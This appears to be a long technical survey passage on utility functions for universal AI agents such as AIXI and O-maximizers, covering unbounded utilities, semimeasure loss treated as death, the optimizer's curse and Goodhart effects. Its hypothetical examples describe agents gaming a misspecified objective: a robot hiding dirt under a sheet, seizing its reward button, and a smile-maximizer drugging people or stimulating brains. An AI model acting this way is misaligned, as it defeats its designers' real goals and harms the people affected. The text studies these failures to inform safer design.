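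In most practical reinforcement learning, however, a reward depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it says that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories $h$ and $h'$ multiplies the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1:

$$u(t \cdot h) - u(t \cdot h') = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(h) - u(h')\big)$$

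The sandwich eater violates this axiom. Peanut butter followed by jam is better than peanut butter twice, so the axiom implies that jam alone is better than peanut butter alone. But jam followed by peanut butter is also better than jam twice, which implies the opposite. No reward that depends only on the current sandwich can express the eater's preference, even with a discount factor that varies from step to step. The problem disappears if each percept also includes the previous sandwich, because the reward can then depend on both sandwiches.

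Other goals violate the original four axioms, and O-maximizers can't pursue those either. Bowling and colleagues give an example with a constraint. To illustrate it, suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for deliveries and −1 for safety when it drives fast, and 0 for deliveries and +1 for safety when it drives slowly. The goal is to maximize expected deliveries, provided that the expected safety score isn't negative.

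| Gamble | Expected deliveries | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast for certain | 1 | −1 |
| Fast or slow, 50:50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half "fast for certain", half slow | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half "50:50", half slow | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Under this goal, the 50:50 gamble is better than driving fast for certain, because driving fast for certain breaks the constraint. If each option is mixed equally with driving slowly, the ranking reverses, because both mixtures satisfy the constraint and the one that includes "fast for certain" delivers more. This violates independence, so no utility function on histories represents the goal. A designer who wants to limit expected harm, which seems natural, has to add the limit to the O-maximizer's rule separately from the utility function.

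This doesn't contradict the proof that every agent is an O-maximizer. That proof covers one fixed deterministic policy, and the utility function for that policy need not sensibly rank gambles the agent never faces. If the probabilities change, the constrained robot drives differently, and imitating it would require a new $U_\pi$. In the example above, the best policy is to toss a coin between fast and slow, which no utility function can make strictly best.

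### What the designer has to write down

For goals that do satisfy the axioms, a history-dependent reward can express everything an O-maximizer's utility function can. The two designs differ in what evaluates the history, and when. Tyler called the evaluator a critic, and argued that an agent has to reconstruct the goal from the reward signal if the critic is part of the environment, whereas the designer can build the goal in directly if the critic is part of the agent.

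Building a utility function in directly is hard, and Cohen doubts that anyone could do it for an agent in the real world. To write a function on histories, a designer has to know what each string of actions and observations implies about the state of the world and how good that state is, and then encode this knowledge in a program. A camera with 100 by 100 black-and-white pixels can produce $2^{10{,}000}$ different images in every cycle. A rule that recognizes a clean floor in most of them may still assign maximum utility when a robot sweeps the dirt under the rug.

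With reward, the designer doesn't need such a rule in advance. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where the designer's preferences are about their own observations, which may include more than the agent's. The owner of the cleaning robot can lift the rug, see the dirt and not press the button. An O-maximizer's utility function can account for what the owner saw only if the robot receives the owner's verdict as a percept and $U$ specifies how much weight to give it.

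## When the expected utilities are well defined

A designer can write down any function $U$ on histories, but some functions have no usable expected value under the universal mixture. AIXI avoids this problem if its rewards are bounded, because a fixed lifetime or a discount then keeps their sum bounded too. An O-maximizer that lives for $m$ cycles and can receive only finitely many percepts also avoids it, because it has finitely many possible histories and so its utility is bounded. The problem can arise when the agent lives forever or when a single percept can contain an arbitrarily large number.

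### Utilities that grow faster than their weights shrink

Suppose $U$ counts the paperclips an agent sees over an endless life. One possible environment tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes $n$ tosses, it shows the agent $2^n$ paperclips. The chance of needing $n$ tosses is $2^{-n}$, so each $n$ adds $2^{-n} \times 2^n = 1$ to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. If the program for this environment takes 200 bits, its weight is $2^{-200}$, but an infinite expected utility multiplied by that weight is still infinite. The environment ignores the agent's actions, so every policy has infinite expected utility and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

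A utility function that grows more slowly doesn't help. If $U$ is the logarithm of the number of paperclips, the environment can show enough paperclips for $U$ to reach $2^n$. A comment on Paul Christiano's essay *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues more generally that, for any unbounded computable utility function, a program can pick a utility at random and then search for an outcome that reaches it.

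De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, had already proved a similar result using only deterministic environments. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability.
- A program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code, such as 2 to the power minus the code's length.
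- $U$ depends only on percepts, and a program can find finite percept sequences that guarantee as much utility as one likes.

The proof uses a list of programs that take no input and print a number. Let $B(j)$ be the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs prints, ignoring those that never finish. For any computable function $f$, $B(j)$ exceeds $f(j)$ for infinitely many $j$. De Blanc turns each program that prints a number into an environment. This environment repeats the percepts the agent has already received, runs the program to obtain its number $N$, searches for a continuation with a utility of at least $N$, and outputs that continuation.

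For each $j$, the environment built from the program that prints $B(j)$ has utility at least $B(j)$. By the second assumption, 1 divided by its weight is at most some computable function of $j$, which $B(j)$ exceeds infinitely often. So infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility. The same problem arises after any history, because one can build a new set of environments that agree with it.

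If $U$ has a lower bound, every policy's expected utility is therefore infinite. If $U$ is unbounded in both directions, the positive terms sum to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, so the expected utility is undefined. An O-maximizer's utility function may depend on actions, and the theorem doesn't cover every such function. For example, if paperclips count only after the agent has pressed a button, a policy of never pressing it has an expected utility of 0. De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), has a simpler statement. In its setting, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

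### What the remedies cost

De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy is to bound the utility function. If $U$ always lies between 0 and 1, so does every expected utility. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* recounts the economist Robert Aumann's separate argument for a bound. If utilities were unbounded, then for any chance of success, however small, some prize would justify giving up a long and happy life for the gamble.

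With a bounded utility function, further gains beyond some point add almost nothing to the agent's utility. Suppose an agent that saves $n$ lives has utility $n/(n+1000)$. Saving 100,000 people for certain then has a utility of 0.9901. A 99 percent chance of saving a trillion, with nobody saved otherwise, has an expected utility just below 0.99, so the agent turns it down. A higher bound moves this point further out and still guarantees that expected utilities exist, but it gives unlikely outcomes more influence, and they can outweigh the likely ones. If utility is the number of lives saved, up to a bound of $10^{100}$, a 100-bit program that predicts the full amount adds about $10^{70}$ to the expected utility, far more than any likely outcome.

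Discounting is one way to impose a bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total can't exceed 100. This works only if the individual rewards are bounded, because multiplying an infinite expected reward by $\gamma^5$ leaves it infinite. Discounting also changes the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 cycles from now counts about 1/23,000 as much as the same reward now.

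One could instead keep unbounded utilities and compare policies by some rule other than expected utility, but Christiano shows that this leaves few options. The example is a gamble with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of a prize worth 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 9, and so on. Every branch can be improved by replacing "nothing" with a coin toss between nothing and the prize worth 1, that prize with a coin toss between nothing and the prize worth 3, and so on. But the new gamble gives each prize the same probability as the old one, so it is the same gamble. Anyone with unbounded utilities of this kind must therefore deny that improving every branch improves a gamble. Some commenters replied that an agent need only compare gambles with finitely many outcomes. That doesn't help AIXI, because its prior is a gamble over infinitely many environments.

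A different prior could also help, such as one that divides a hypothesis's weight by $N$ if it predicts a utility of $N$. Then no predicted utility, however large, could dominate the calculation. The universal mixture has no such penalty, since a short program can specify an enormous number. But the penalty makes the agent's beliefs depend on its goals. An agent that really could save a billion people would need about 30 more bits of evidence to believe it than under the ordinary prior. De Blanc also mentions using a smaller class of environments, but then the agent is no longer guaranteed to be able to learn every computable environment.

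Uncomputable utility functions can also fall outside the theorem. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a percept sequence equal to its Kolmogorov complexity. Its expected value is finite under a prior that gives the $i$-th program in a list a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$, because that program's output has a complexity of only about $\log i$ bits. Under the universal mixture, however, its expected value is infinite. Sequences that encode an $n$-bit number have a total weight of at least about $1/n^2$, and most have a complexity of about $n$. They therefore contribute at least about $1/n$ to the expected value, and the sum of $1/n$ over all $n$ is infinite.

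### When waiting is always better

A bounded utility function may still have no best policy. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and gets a reward only the first time it takes action 1. The reward is $1 - 1/t$ if this happens in cycle $t$. Taking action 1 for the first time one cycle later would always give a higher reward, but never taking it gives 0.

A designer could accept a nearly optimal policy, such as acting in cycle 100. But an agent that replans in every cycle may postpone acting forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that looks only two cycles ahead, in an environment where acting earns a reward of 1/2 in the first cycle, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on. In the first cycle, the agent plans to wait once and receive 2/3, but in the second it plans to wait again for 3/4. It has a best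 plan in every cycle, but it keeps waiting and never receives a reward.

Its moving horizon causes these reversals. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if the discounts it uses at different ages agree on all future cycles, up to a constant factor. In effect, it must keep the same utility function for life, as an O-maximizer does. If the discount depends only on how far away a reward is, it must be geometric, $\gamma^t$. A geometric discount also solves Wyeth and Hutter's example, where the best time to act becomes cycle 4 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and cycle 32 with $\gamma = 0.999$.

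Wyeth and Hutter's general condition is that $U$ must be continuous. For every infinite history $h$,

$$U(h) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\; \inf_{h'} U(h') = \lim_{n\to\infty}\; \sup_{h'} U(h')$$

where $h'$ runs over all histories that share the first $n$ cycles of $h$. In other words, what happens after cycle $n$ can change the utility only by an amount that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Discounted rewards satisfy this. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 100 cycles adds less than 0.0003. The example with reward $1 - 1/t$ fails at the history in which the agent waits forever. That history has utility 0, but however long the agent has waited, it could still get almost 1.

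Continuity guarantees a best policy when the agent has finitely many actions and percepts. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest value possible. Infinitely many of them choose the same first action, and infinitely many of those also agree on what to do in cycle 2 after each percept. Continuing in this way defines a limit policy, which agrees with some members of the sequence for as many cycles as one likes. By continuity, its value is the highest possible. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for discounted rewards, and Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument for utility functions. In the waiting example a limit policy also exists, but it is the policy of waiting forever. With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous function is bounded, so the condition also rules out the infinite expectations in de Blanc's theorem.

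But continuity excludes some natural goals. Suppose an agent with an endless life has utility 1 if it never presses a certain button and 0 otherwise. This function is not continuous, because after any number of cycles the agent could still press the button. The best policy is still never to press, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist. A designer could make the goal continuous by subtracting $2^{-n}$ for a press in cycle $n$, but the agent would then have almost no reason to avoid pressing late in its life.

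### Missing probability as death

Even a continuous function on infinite histories leaves one case open, because the universal mixture is only a semimeasure. The probability missing from its predictions of the next percept is the semimeasure loss:

$$L_\xi(h_{<k}\,a_k) = 1 - \sum_{e_k} \xi(e_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

The missing probability comes from programs that stop producing percepts, so either $U$ must assign a value to histories that stop, or the theory needs another rule for that probability.

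Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*) interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent chooses each action after receiving a percept, so if the percepts stop, it never acts again. They prove that AIXI's standard value for a policy stays the same if the agent enters a permanent state with a reward of 0 wherever the environment would have stopped. AIXI therefore treats death as zero reward forever, although its definition doesn't specify a reward for death.

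Hutter's original infinite-horizon formula can lead to poor choices because it ignores rewards in futures that end. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues without further reward. The second action has the higher value under the original formula, but the first has the higher standard value.

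With the value of death fixed at zero, the agent's behavior depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose a robot earns an average reward of 0.6 per cycle and discounts with $\gamma = 0.9$. Working forever is worth 6, and an action that certainly ends its history is worth 0, so it keeps working. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, working is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the robot chooses death. In an environment that never ends, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy equally and leave the robot's choices the same. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value, and if all rewards are negative, it takes the first available action that is certain to kill it.

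They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety mechanism, because an agent designed this way would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They also note that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. If the agent finds no easy way to do so, it has reason to look for a harder one, regardless of the harm to those around it.

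An agent that has to learn its environment also becomes overconfident about its survival. Suppose that under one hypothesis each cycle carries a 10 percent risk of death, and that another hypothesis is identical except that the risk is zero. If they start with equal weight and the agent survives 50 cycles, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis falls to $0.9^{50}$ of the other's, or about half a percent. This happens even if the dangerous hypothesis is true, because only the agent's death would have been evidence for it. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk on its actual path approaches zero. It can still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

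### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. When a program stops producing percepts, it may have failed as a predictor even though the agent is still alive. In that case the missing probability belongs to some continuation of the history, but the agent doesn't know which.

For a single percept, suppose the prior gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3, leaving 0.2 missing. The true probability of A could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. If A has utility 10 and B has utility 0, the expected utility lies between 5 and 7. A cautious agent can use the lowest value, 5. In general, let the core of $\nu$ be the set of all probability distributions $p$ that give every event at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it. For bounded utilities and the semimeasures in question, the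 lowest expected utility in this set equals the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet:

$$\oint U\, d\nu = \min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)} \int U\, dp$$

An agent that maximizes this value chooses the policy with the best worst case. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for non-negative utilities, this value equals an ordinary expected utility that gives each stopped history the utility of its worst possible continuation. The agent's choices therefore still fit standard utility theory, with stopped histories added to the possible outcomes. Under the death interpretation, a designer can give stopped histories other values, such as one worse than every continuation. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral can't represent every such assignment.

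They illustrate the difference with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 pays a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before paying. Rewards in cycle $t$ count $2^{-t}$. Always taking the safe action is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 1 = 1$$

If the agent always takes the risky action, it receives the reward in cycle $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so under the death interpretation the policy is worth

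$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The safe policy is better. Finding the worst case under the ignorance interpretation requires knowing which rewards are possible in principle. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation after an apparent ending gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

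| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Count only futures that never end | 1 | 0 |
| Death: keep past rewards, then 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards lowers the worst-case value from 4/3 to 2/3, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. The worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove the general result that if the possible rewards are finitely many non-negative numbers including 0, and the discounts have a finite sum, then the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals AIXI's standard value.

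The two interpretations again lead to different behavior when rewards are negative. If the designer subtracts 1 from every possible reward, the worst case of every policy falls by the same amount, so a worst-case agent's preferences don't change. If possible rewards run from −1 to 0, the robot that earns −0.4 per cycle treats an apparent ending as a reward of −1 in every later cycle. Working is worth −4 and ending its history is worth −10, so it keeps working. The suicidal behavior therefore comes from the death interpretation, not from the semimeasure itself.

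### What the worst case makes computable

The worst-case rule also has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a non-negative utility function is continuous and lower semicomputable, and the semimeasure is lower semicomputable, then the worst-case value is lower semicomputable too, meaning that a program can approach it from below with estimates that never fall. The same holds for the value of the best policy.

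When a program starts estimating the semimeasure, nearly all the probability is missing. As the computation continues, the program assigns more of the probability to particular percepts. The worst-case rule already counts the missing part at the lowest possible utility, so these assignments can only raise the estimate of expected utility. Under the death interpretation with negative rewards, the estimate can fall, because a history the program had treated as ended may turn out to continue with further losses.

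This doesn't make the best action computable. It also doesn't improve Leike and Hutter's result that a nearly optimal AIXI is limit computable, because their proof needs only the weaker property. It may help prove that AIXI*tl*, the version with limits on program length and computing time, approaches AIXI as those limits grow, although this also depends on the strength of its proof system.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, since an agent could equally use the best case or some value in between. In a post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth counts the result as one line of evidence that pessimism may be natural, and says that its implications for rationality need further study. The worst-case value is easier to approximate, but that is a weak reason for an agent to act on it. The paper suggests looking instead for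 a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities. Solomonoff's rescaling ignores any program that has stopped predicting, and in the perilous environment it makes the risky policy worth twice as much as the safe one.

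## Which expected utilities the agent must get right

An expected utility can exist and still be wrong. No designer can check $U$ on every history, so it matters which mistakes would change what the agent does. In the abstract that Tyler posted, Dewey calls the requirements for a well-behaved agent "design conditions".

### What a history is worth

People care about rooms and patients, and a history is only evidence about them. The correct value of a history is therefore itself an expected utility:

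$$U^*(h) = \sum_w P(w \mid h)\, u(w)$$

Here $w$ is an outcome that the history may indicate, and $u(w)$ is how much people value it. The probability $P(w \mid h)$ is the third input in Hay's formula. The O-maximizer does not take this probability as a separate input, so the designer has to build it into $U$.

Suppose the cleaning robot's camera shows a clean floor at the end of the day. The floor is clean with probability 0.90, there is dirt under the rug with probability 0.08, and with probability 0.02 the camera has frozen on an old picture and the floor is filthy. If these outcomes have utilities 1, 0.2 and 0, the expected utility of the history is 0.90 + 0.016 + 0 = 0.916. A $U$ that depends only on the picture assigns the history a utility of 1.

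According to Dewey, a proper $U$ should reflect the reliability of the sensors, inferences about distant events, and differences between outcomes that humans value differently. If the history shows that the robot has moved its thermometer next to the heater, later readings should count for less. A robot that posts medicine to another city sees only a parcel leaving and perhaps a message weeks later, but $U$ has to score the patient's recovery. A house may be quiet in the evening because the children are asleep or because they are missing. The score has to reflect any evidence in the history about which it is. Without such evidence, no function of the history can separate the two cases, and the best score available is the average.

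### Which errors change the choice

Let $P(h \mid a)$ be the probability of history $h$ if the agent takes action $a$. The action's true expected utility is

$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U^*(h)$$

The agent calculates with $U$ instead of $U^*$, so it gives the action a score of $V(a) + d(a)$, where

$$d(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a)\,\big(U(h) - U^*(h)\big)$$

is the probability-weighted error. If $a$ is the best action, the agent still chooses it as long as, for every rival $b$,

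$$d(b) - d(a) < V(a) - V(b)$$

So the errors in two actions' expected utilities have to differ by less than the true values do. If $U$ is 0.3 too high on every history, the errors cancel and the agent's choices stay the same. An error on an improbable history counts only in proportion to that history's probability. If $U$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the two errors differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the agent loses at most that much. For example, if $U$ is accurate to within 0.05, the agent loses at most 0.1. But $U$ would have to be that accurate even on histories nobody has thought of, and a designer will rarely have grounds to guarantee that.

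Suppose $U$ gives a score of 1 to histories in which the robot has covered a dirty floor with a clean white sheet, because the floor looks clean. People would give these histories 0. The robot can clean the floor, sort the laundry lying on it, or deliberately spread the sheet. Cleaning never involves the sheet. Sorting the laundry accidentally leaves a sheet over the dirt with probability 0.01, and otherwise the utility is 0.5. Spreading the sheet deliberately works with probability 0.95, and otherwise the sheet tears and the utility is 0.2.

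| Action | Probability of the covered floor | True value | Error | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: clean | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| *b*: sort laundry | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| *c*: spread the sheet | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

For the laundry, the error of 0.01 is far below the gap of 0.245, so the robot still cleans. For the sheet, the error of 0.95 exceeds the gap of 0.73, so the robot covers the dirt, even though the mistake in $U$ is the same. A designer who had considered only the first two actions would call the mistake negligible. Tests would seem to confirm this, because a robot that chooses between those two always cleans and never produces a covered floor.

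If spreading the sheet works with probability $p$, its expected utility is $0.2 + 0.8p$, which is higher than 0.74 when $p$ is above 0.675. A clumsy robot with this $U$ therefore cleans, while a more skilful one spreads the sheet. The designer could also prevent the bad choice by having $U$ score the covered floor below about 0.77, even if that score isn't exactly right. With a score of 0.5, for example, spreading the sheet would have an expected utility of 0.485.

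An action can also make a faulty history probable by allowing a later action that leads to it. Suppose sorting the laundry puts the sheet within reach, so that the robot can spread it in the next cycle. An agent that plans with AIXI's alternating maxima counts that option when it scores sorting the laundry, and the score rises from 0.505 to 0.96. So a designer can dismiss an error as improbable only if no sequence of actions would make it probable.

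Overrating a bad history is usually more dangerous than underrating a good one. If $U$ underrates only the best action, the loss can't exceed the gap to the second best. For example, if $U$ scored cleaning 0.3 too low and were otherwise correct, the robot would sort laundry, for a loss of 0.245. But the loss from overrating a single action can be as large as the full gap between the best and worst actions.

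### The optimizer's curse

A designer who doesn't know where $U$ is wrong can treat its errors as random. The agent picks the action with the highest score, and an action is more likely to have the highest score if its error is positive. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Andrew Gelman and two co-authors described it independently a year later, as Gelman recounts in *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

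Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\hat V$ be the estimates, $a^*$ the action with the highest estimate, and $a'$ the action that is truly best. Then

$$\hat V(a^*) - V(a^*) \;\ge\; \hat V(a^*) - V(a') \;\ge\; \hat V(a') - V(a')$$

The first step holds because $a'$ is truly at least as good as $a^*$, and the second because $a^*$ has the highest estimate. If each estimate is right on average, the last expression averages zero, so the estimate for $a^*$ can't be too low on average.

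The size of the overestimate depends on the number of options. If all of them are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-rated of three is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the highest-rated of four by 1.03 and the highest-rated of ten by 1.54. With 30 options the figure is about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and with a million it is about 4.9. If ten actions are each worth 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 0.65.

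The agent loses nothing in this example, because all ten actions are equally good. Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not necessarily a bad decision. The estimate would still mislead anyone who relied on it when deciding whether to let the agent act.

Real differences between the options weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$ and errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their original figures for the overrating were too low because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed the mistake in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

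| Gap $\Delta$ | Average overrating, as first published | Average overrating, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Shared errors also reduce how much the agent overrates the option it picks. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75 percent of cases, and the option with the higher estimate is overrated by 0.5 on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average overrating is zero.

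The curse leads to bad decisions when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 dollars each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2 dollars. The other five lose 20 dollars each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100 dollars. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten, usually because that action's estimate is far too high.

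Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Suppose that before making any estimates, one expects actions to be worth about 0, with a standard deviation of 15 dollars. By Bayes' rule, one should then multiply each estimate by

$$\frac{15^2}{15^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its error. An estimate of 100 dollars for one of the unreliable actions shrinks to about 2, while an estimate of 12 for a reliable one stays at 11.8, so the agent now makes the right choice. But if the designer believes that $\sigma$ is 10 for the unreliable actions when it is really 100, the estimate of 100 shrinks only to 69, and the agent takes the losing action after all. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this correction are supposed to come from. *Goodhart's Curse* adds that a search over very many options will tend to find whatever flaws the prior and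 the error estimates contain.

Ben-Haim proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the action that would still reach it under the largest error. For the cleaning robot, the minimum might be 0.5. Suppose the designer thinks the score for cleaning is accurate to within about 0.1 and the score for the sheet to within about 0.5. Cleaning can then tolerate an error 2.4 times the designer's estimate, and the sheet only 0.92 times, so the robot cleans. If the designer thinks both scores are equally accurate, the robot chooses the sheet again. The method therefore helps only a designer who already suspects something is wrong with the sheet.

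An O-maximizer calculates without noise, and its forecasts are correct by its own probabilities and utilities. The curse applies to the designer, who has written one $U$ out of many possible ones without knowing where it is wrong. Its size depends on how much the agent controls what happens. If an action can lead to 100 equally likely histories with independent errors, most of the errors cancel, and the standard deviation of $d(a)$ is only a tenth of that of a single history's error. Choosing among ten equally good actions of this kind overrates the chosen one by about 0.15 times the standard deviation of a single history's error. If each action instead brings about one particular history, the factor is 1.54. A more capable agent is therefore more affected by the curse, both because it has more options and because it can control more precisely which history each one leads to.

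### When optimizing harder does harm

Choosing by an imperfect score is often still the best anyone can do. Suppose each score is the true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread. An option that scores 6 is then worth only 3 on average, but the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value. *Goodhart's Curse* makes a similar point about correlated normal variables, and says that nobody has yet written a convincing account of when optimizing a proxy goes wrong.

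One clear case is a $U$ that leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a situation where a person cares about several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the agent's objective covers only some of the attributes. Suppose a household has 100 hours of work to divide between cleaning floors and doing repairs, and its utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, where $x$ is the hours for floors and $y$ the hours for repairs. At first it spends 20 hours on floors and 80 on repairs, but then it hands the work over to a robot whose $U$ counts only floors.

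| Hours on floors | Hours on repairs | Household's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The first 30 hours that the robot shifts to floors help the household, and the next 30 cancel the gain. If the robot fully maximizes its $U$, the household ends up worse off than before it had a robot. Someone who watched only the early stage would conclude that the robot's goal was a good enough approximation.

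*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* summarizes a related 2022 result by Joar Skalse and colleagues. Under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected reward while lowering the expected true value. It doesn't follow that an agent will find a policy that does this, or that the loss in true value will be large.

*Goodhart's Curse* suggests mild optimization, in which the agent does not push its score as high as it can. One version would choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of its actions. If one action in a thousand is a disaster that $U$ overrates, this agent takes it with a probability of 1 percent, while a strict maximizer takes it every time. But the mild agent usually gives up some value when $U$ is right. It also repeats the choice in every cycle, so the risk of disaster adds up over a long life.

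### How far short programs limit the damage

The universal mixture affects these errors through the probabilities $P(h \mid a)$. Suppose $U$ lies between 0 and 1, and its mistakes matter only in a strange environment whose program is 20 bits longer than that of an ordinary one. If both fit the evidence equally well, the strange environment has about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight, so it can change $d(a)$ by at most about a millionth. A designer can largely ignore $U$'s mistakes in that one environment, though many such environments together may have more weight. If $U$ is unbounded, this limit no longer holds, because a large enough error can outweigh any small probability, and under de Blanc's assumptions the expected utilities don't exist.

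But the mixture penalizes complicated environments, not complicated plans. It assigns probabilities to percepts given the agent's actions, without penalizing the actions themselves. For example, a very short program can describe an environment where each percept repeats the action before it. In that environment, the agent can produce any sequence of a million percepts, however intricate, by choosing the matching actions. Similarly, a robot in an ordinary house can follow an elaborate plan to a history that would take a long program to describe, and the history's probability given those actions may still be close to 1. If $U$ overrates that history, the weighting doesn't prevent the robot from choosing it.

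An agent may also avoid the faulty history because it has wrong beliefs about how to get there. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI need not learn the value of actions it doesn't take. Suppose the robot has never tried the sheet and has two hypotheses left. Under the first, spreading the sheet scores 0.96, as before, and under the second, the sheet always tears and the score is 0.2. If the first hypothesis has weight $w$, the sheet's expected score is $0.2 + 0.76w$, which beats the 0.74 for cleaning only if $w$ is above 0.71. If the first hypothesis's program is two bits longer than the second's, $w$ is 0.2 and the robot cleans. If it is two bits shorter, $w$ is 0.8 and the robot tries the sheet. The designer is lucky in the first case, but the luck may not last, because a robot with many cycles ahead of it can gain from a trial that looks bad for a single cycle.

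Program length is an even weaker safeguard when the designer uses it to calculate $P(w \mid h)$, the probability of what lies behind the percepts. Suppose one program for the house has a clean floor under the rug and another, five bits longer, has dirt there. If the robot never lifts the rug, both programs predict every percept equally well, so the shorter one stays 32 times as probable. The robot will therefore always give the dirt a probability of about 3 percent, even if anyone who knew the family would put it at 50 percent.

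The online discussion of *Save the princess*, an essay about giving AIXI a utility function, includes a more general version of this objection. If the real environment is at least as complex as the agent, the mixture contains only approximations of it. Solomonoff's method selects approximations that predict the percepts well, but there is no reason to expect them to get the utilities right too. A program could predict every camera image and contain nothing that corresponds to the patient in the other city.

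### What each design must get right

The same inequality applies to a reward maximizer, with the sum of the rewards in place of $U$. If the cleaning robot has a 90 percent chance of seizing its button, the expected reward of 900 is all error, and it exceeds the 600 that cleaning is worth. A reward maximizer's reward must therefore stay linked to the designer's goals in every situation the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent never gains by breaking the link.

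*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) classifies the ways this kind of link fails and describes remedies for each. It starts from familiar problems, including misspecified reward functions, wireheading, and distributional shift, where the agent meets situations unlike those it learned from. The designer can correct the first before the agent starts. The other two depend on the situations the agent reaches and the abilities it gains, so a link that has held for years may fail as the agent becomes more capable.

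Seizing a button doesn't change how an O-maximizer's $U$ scores the result, but the designer has to get $U$ right on every history that some course of action can make likely, before knowing what those courses of action are. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a system to recognize positive emotions in people's faces, voices and body language, and then have a more intelligent system bring about as many of these as possible. Soares objects that the highest score would come from mass-producing cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recognizer, a flaw that Hibbard later acknowledged. If the designer then requires real humans, the system can drug them, and if the designer forbids drugs, it can stimulate their brains directly. In terms of the inequality, each patch lowers the score of one overrated action, and the agent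 then chooses another overrated action.

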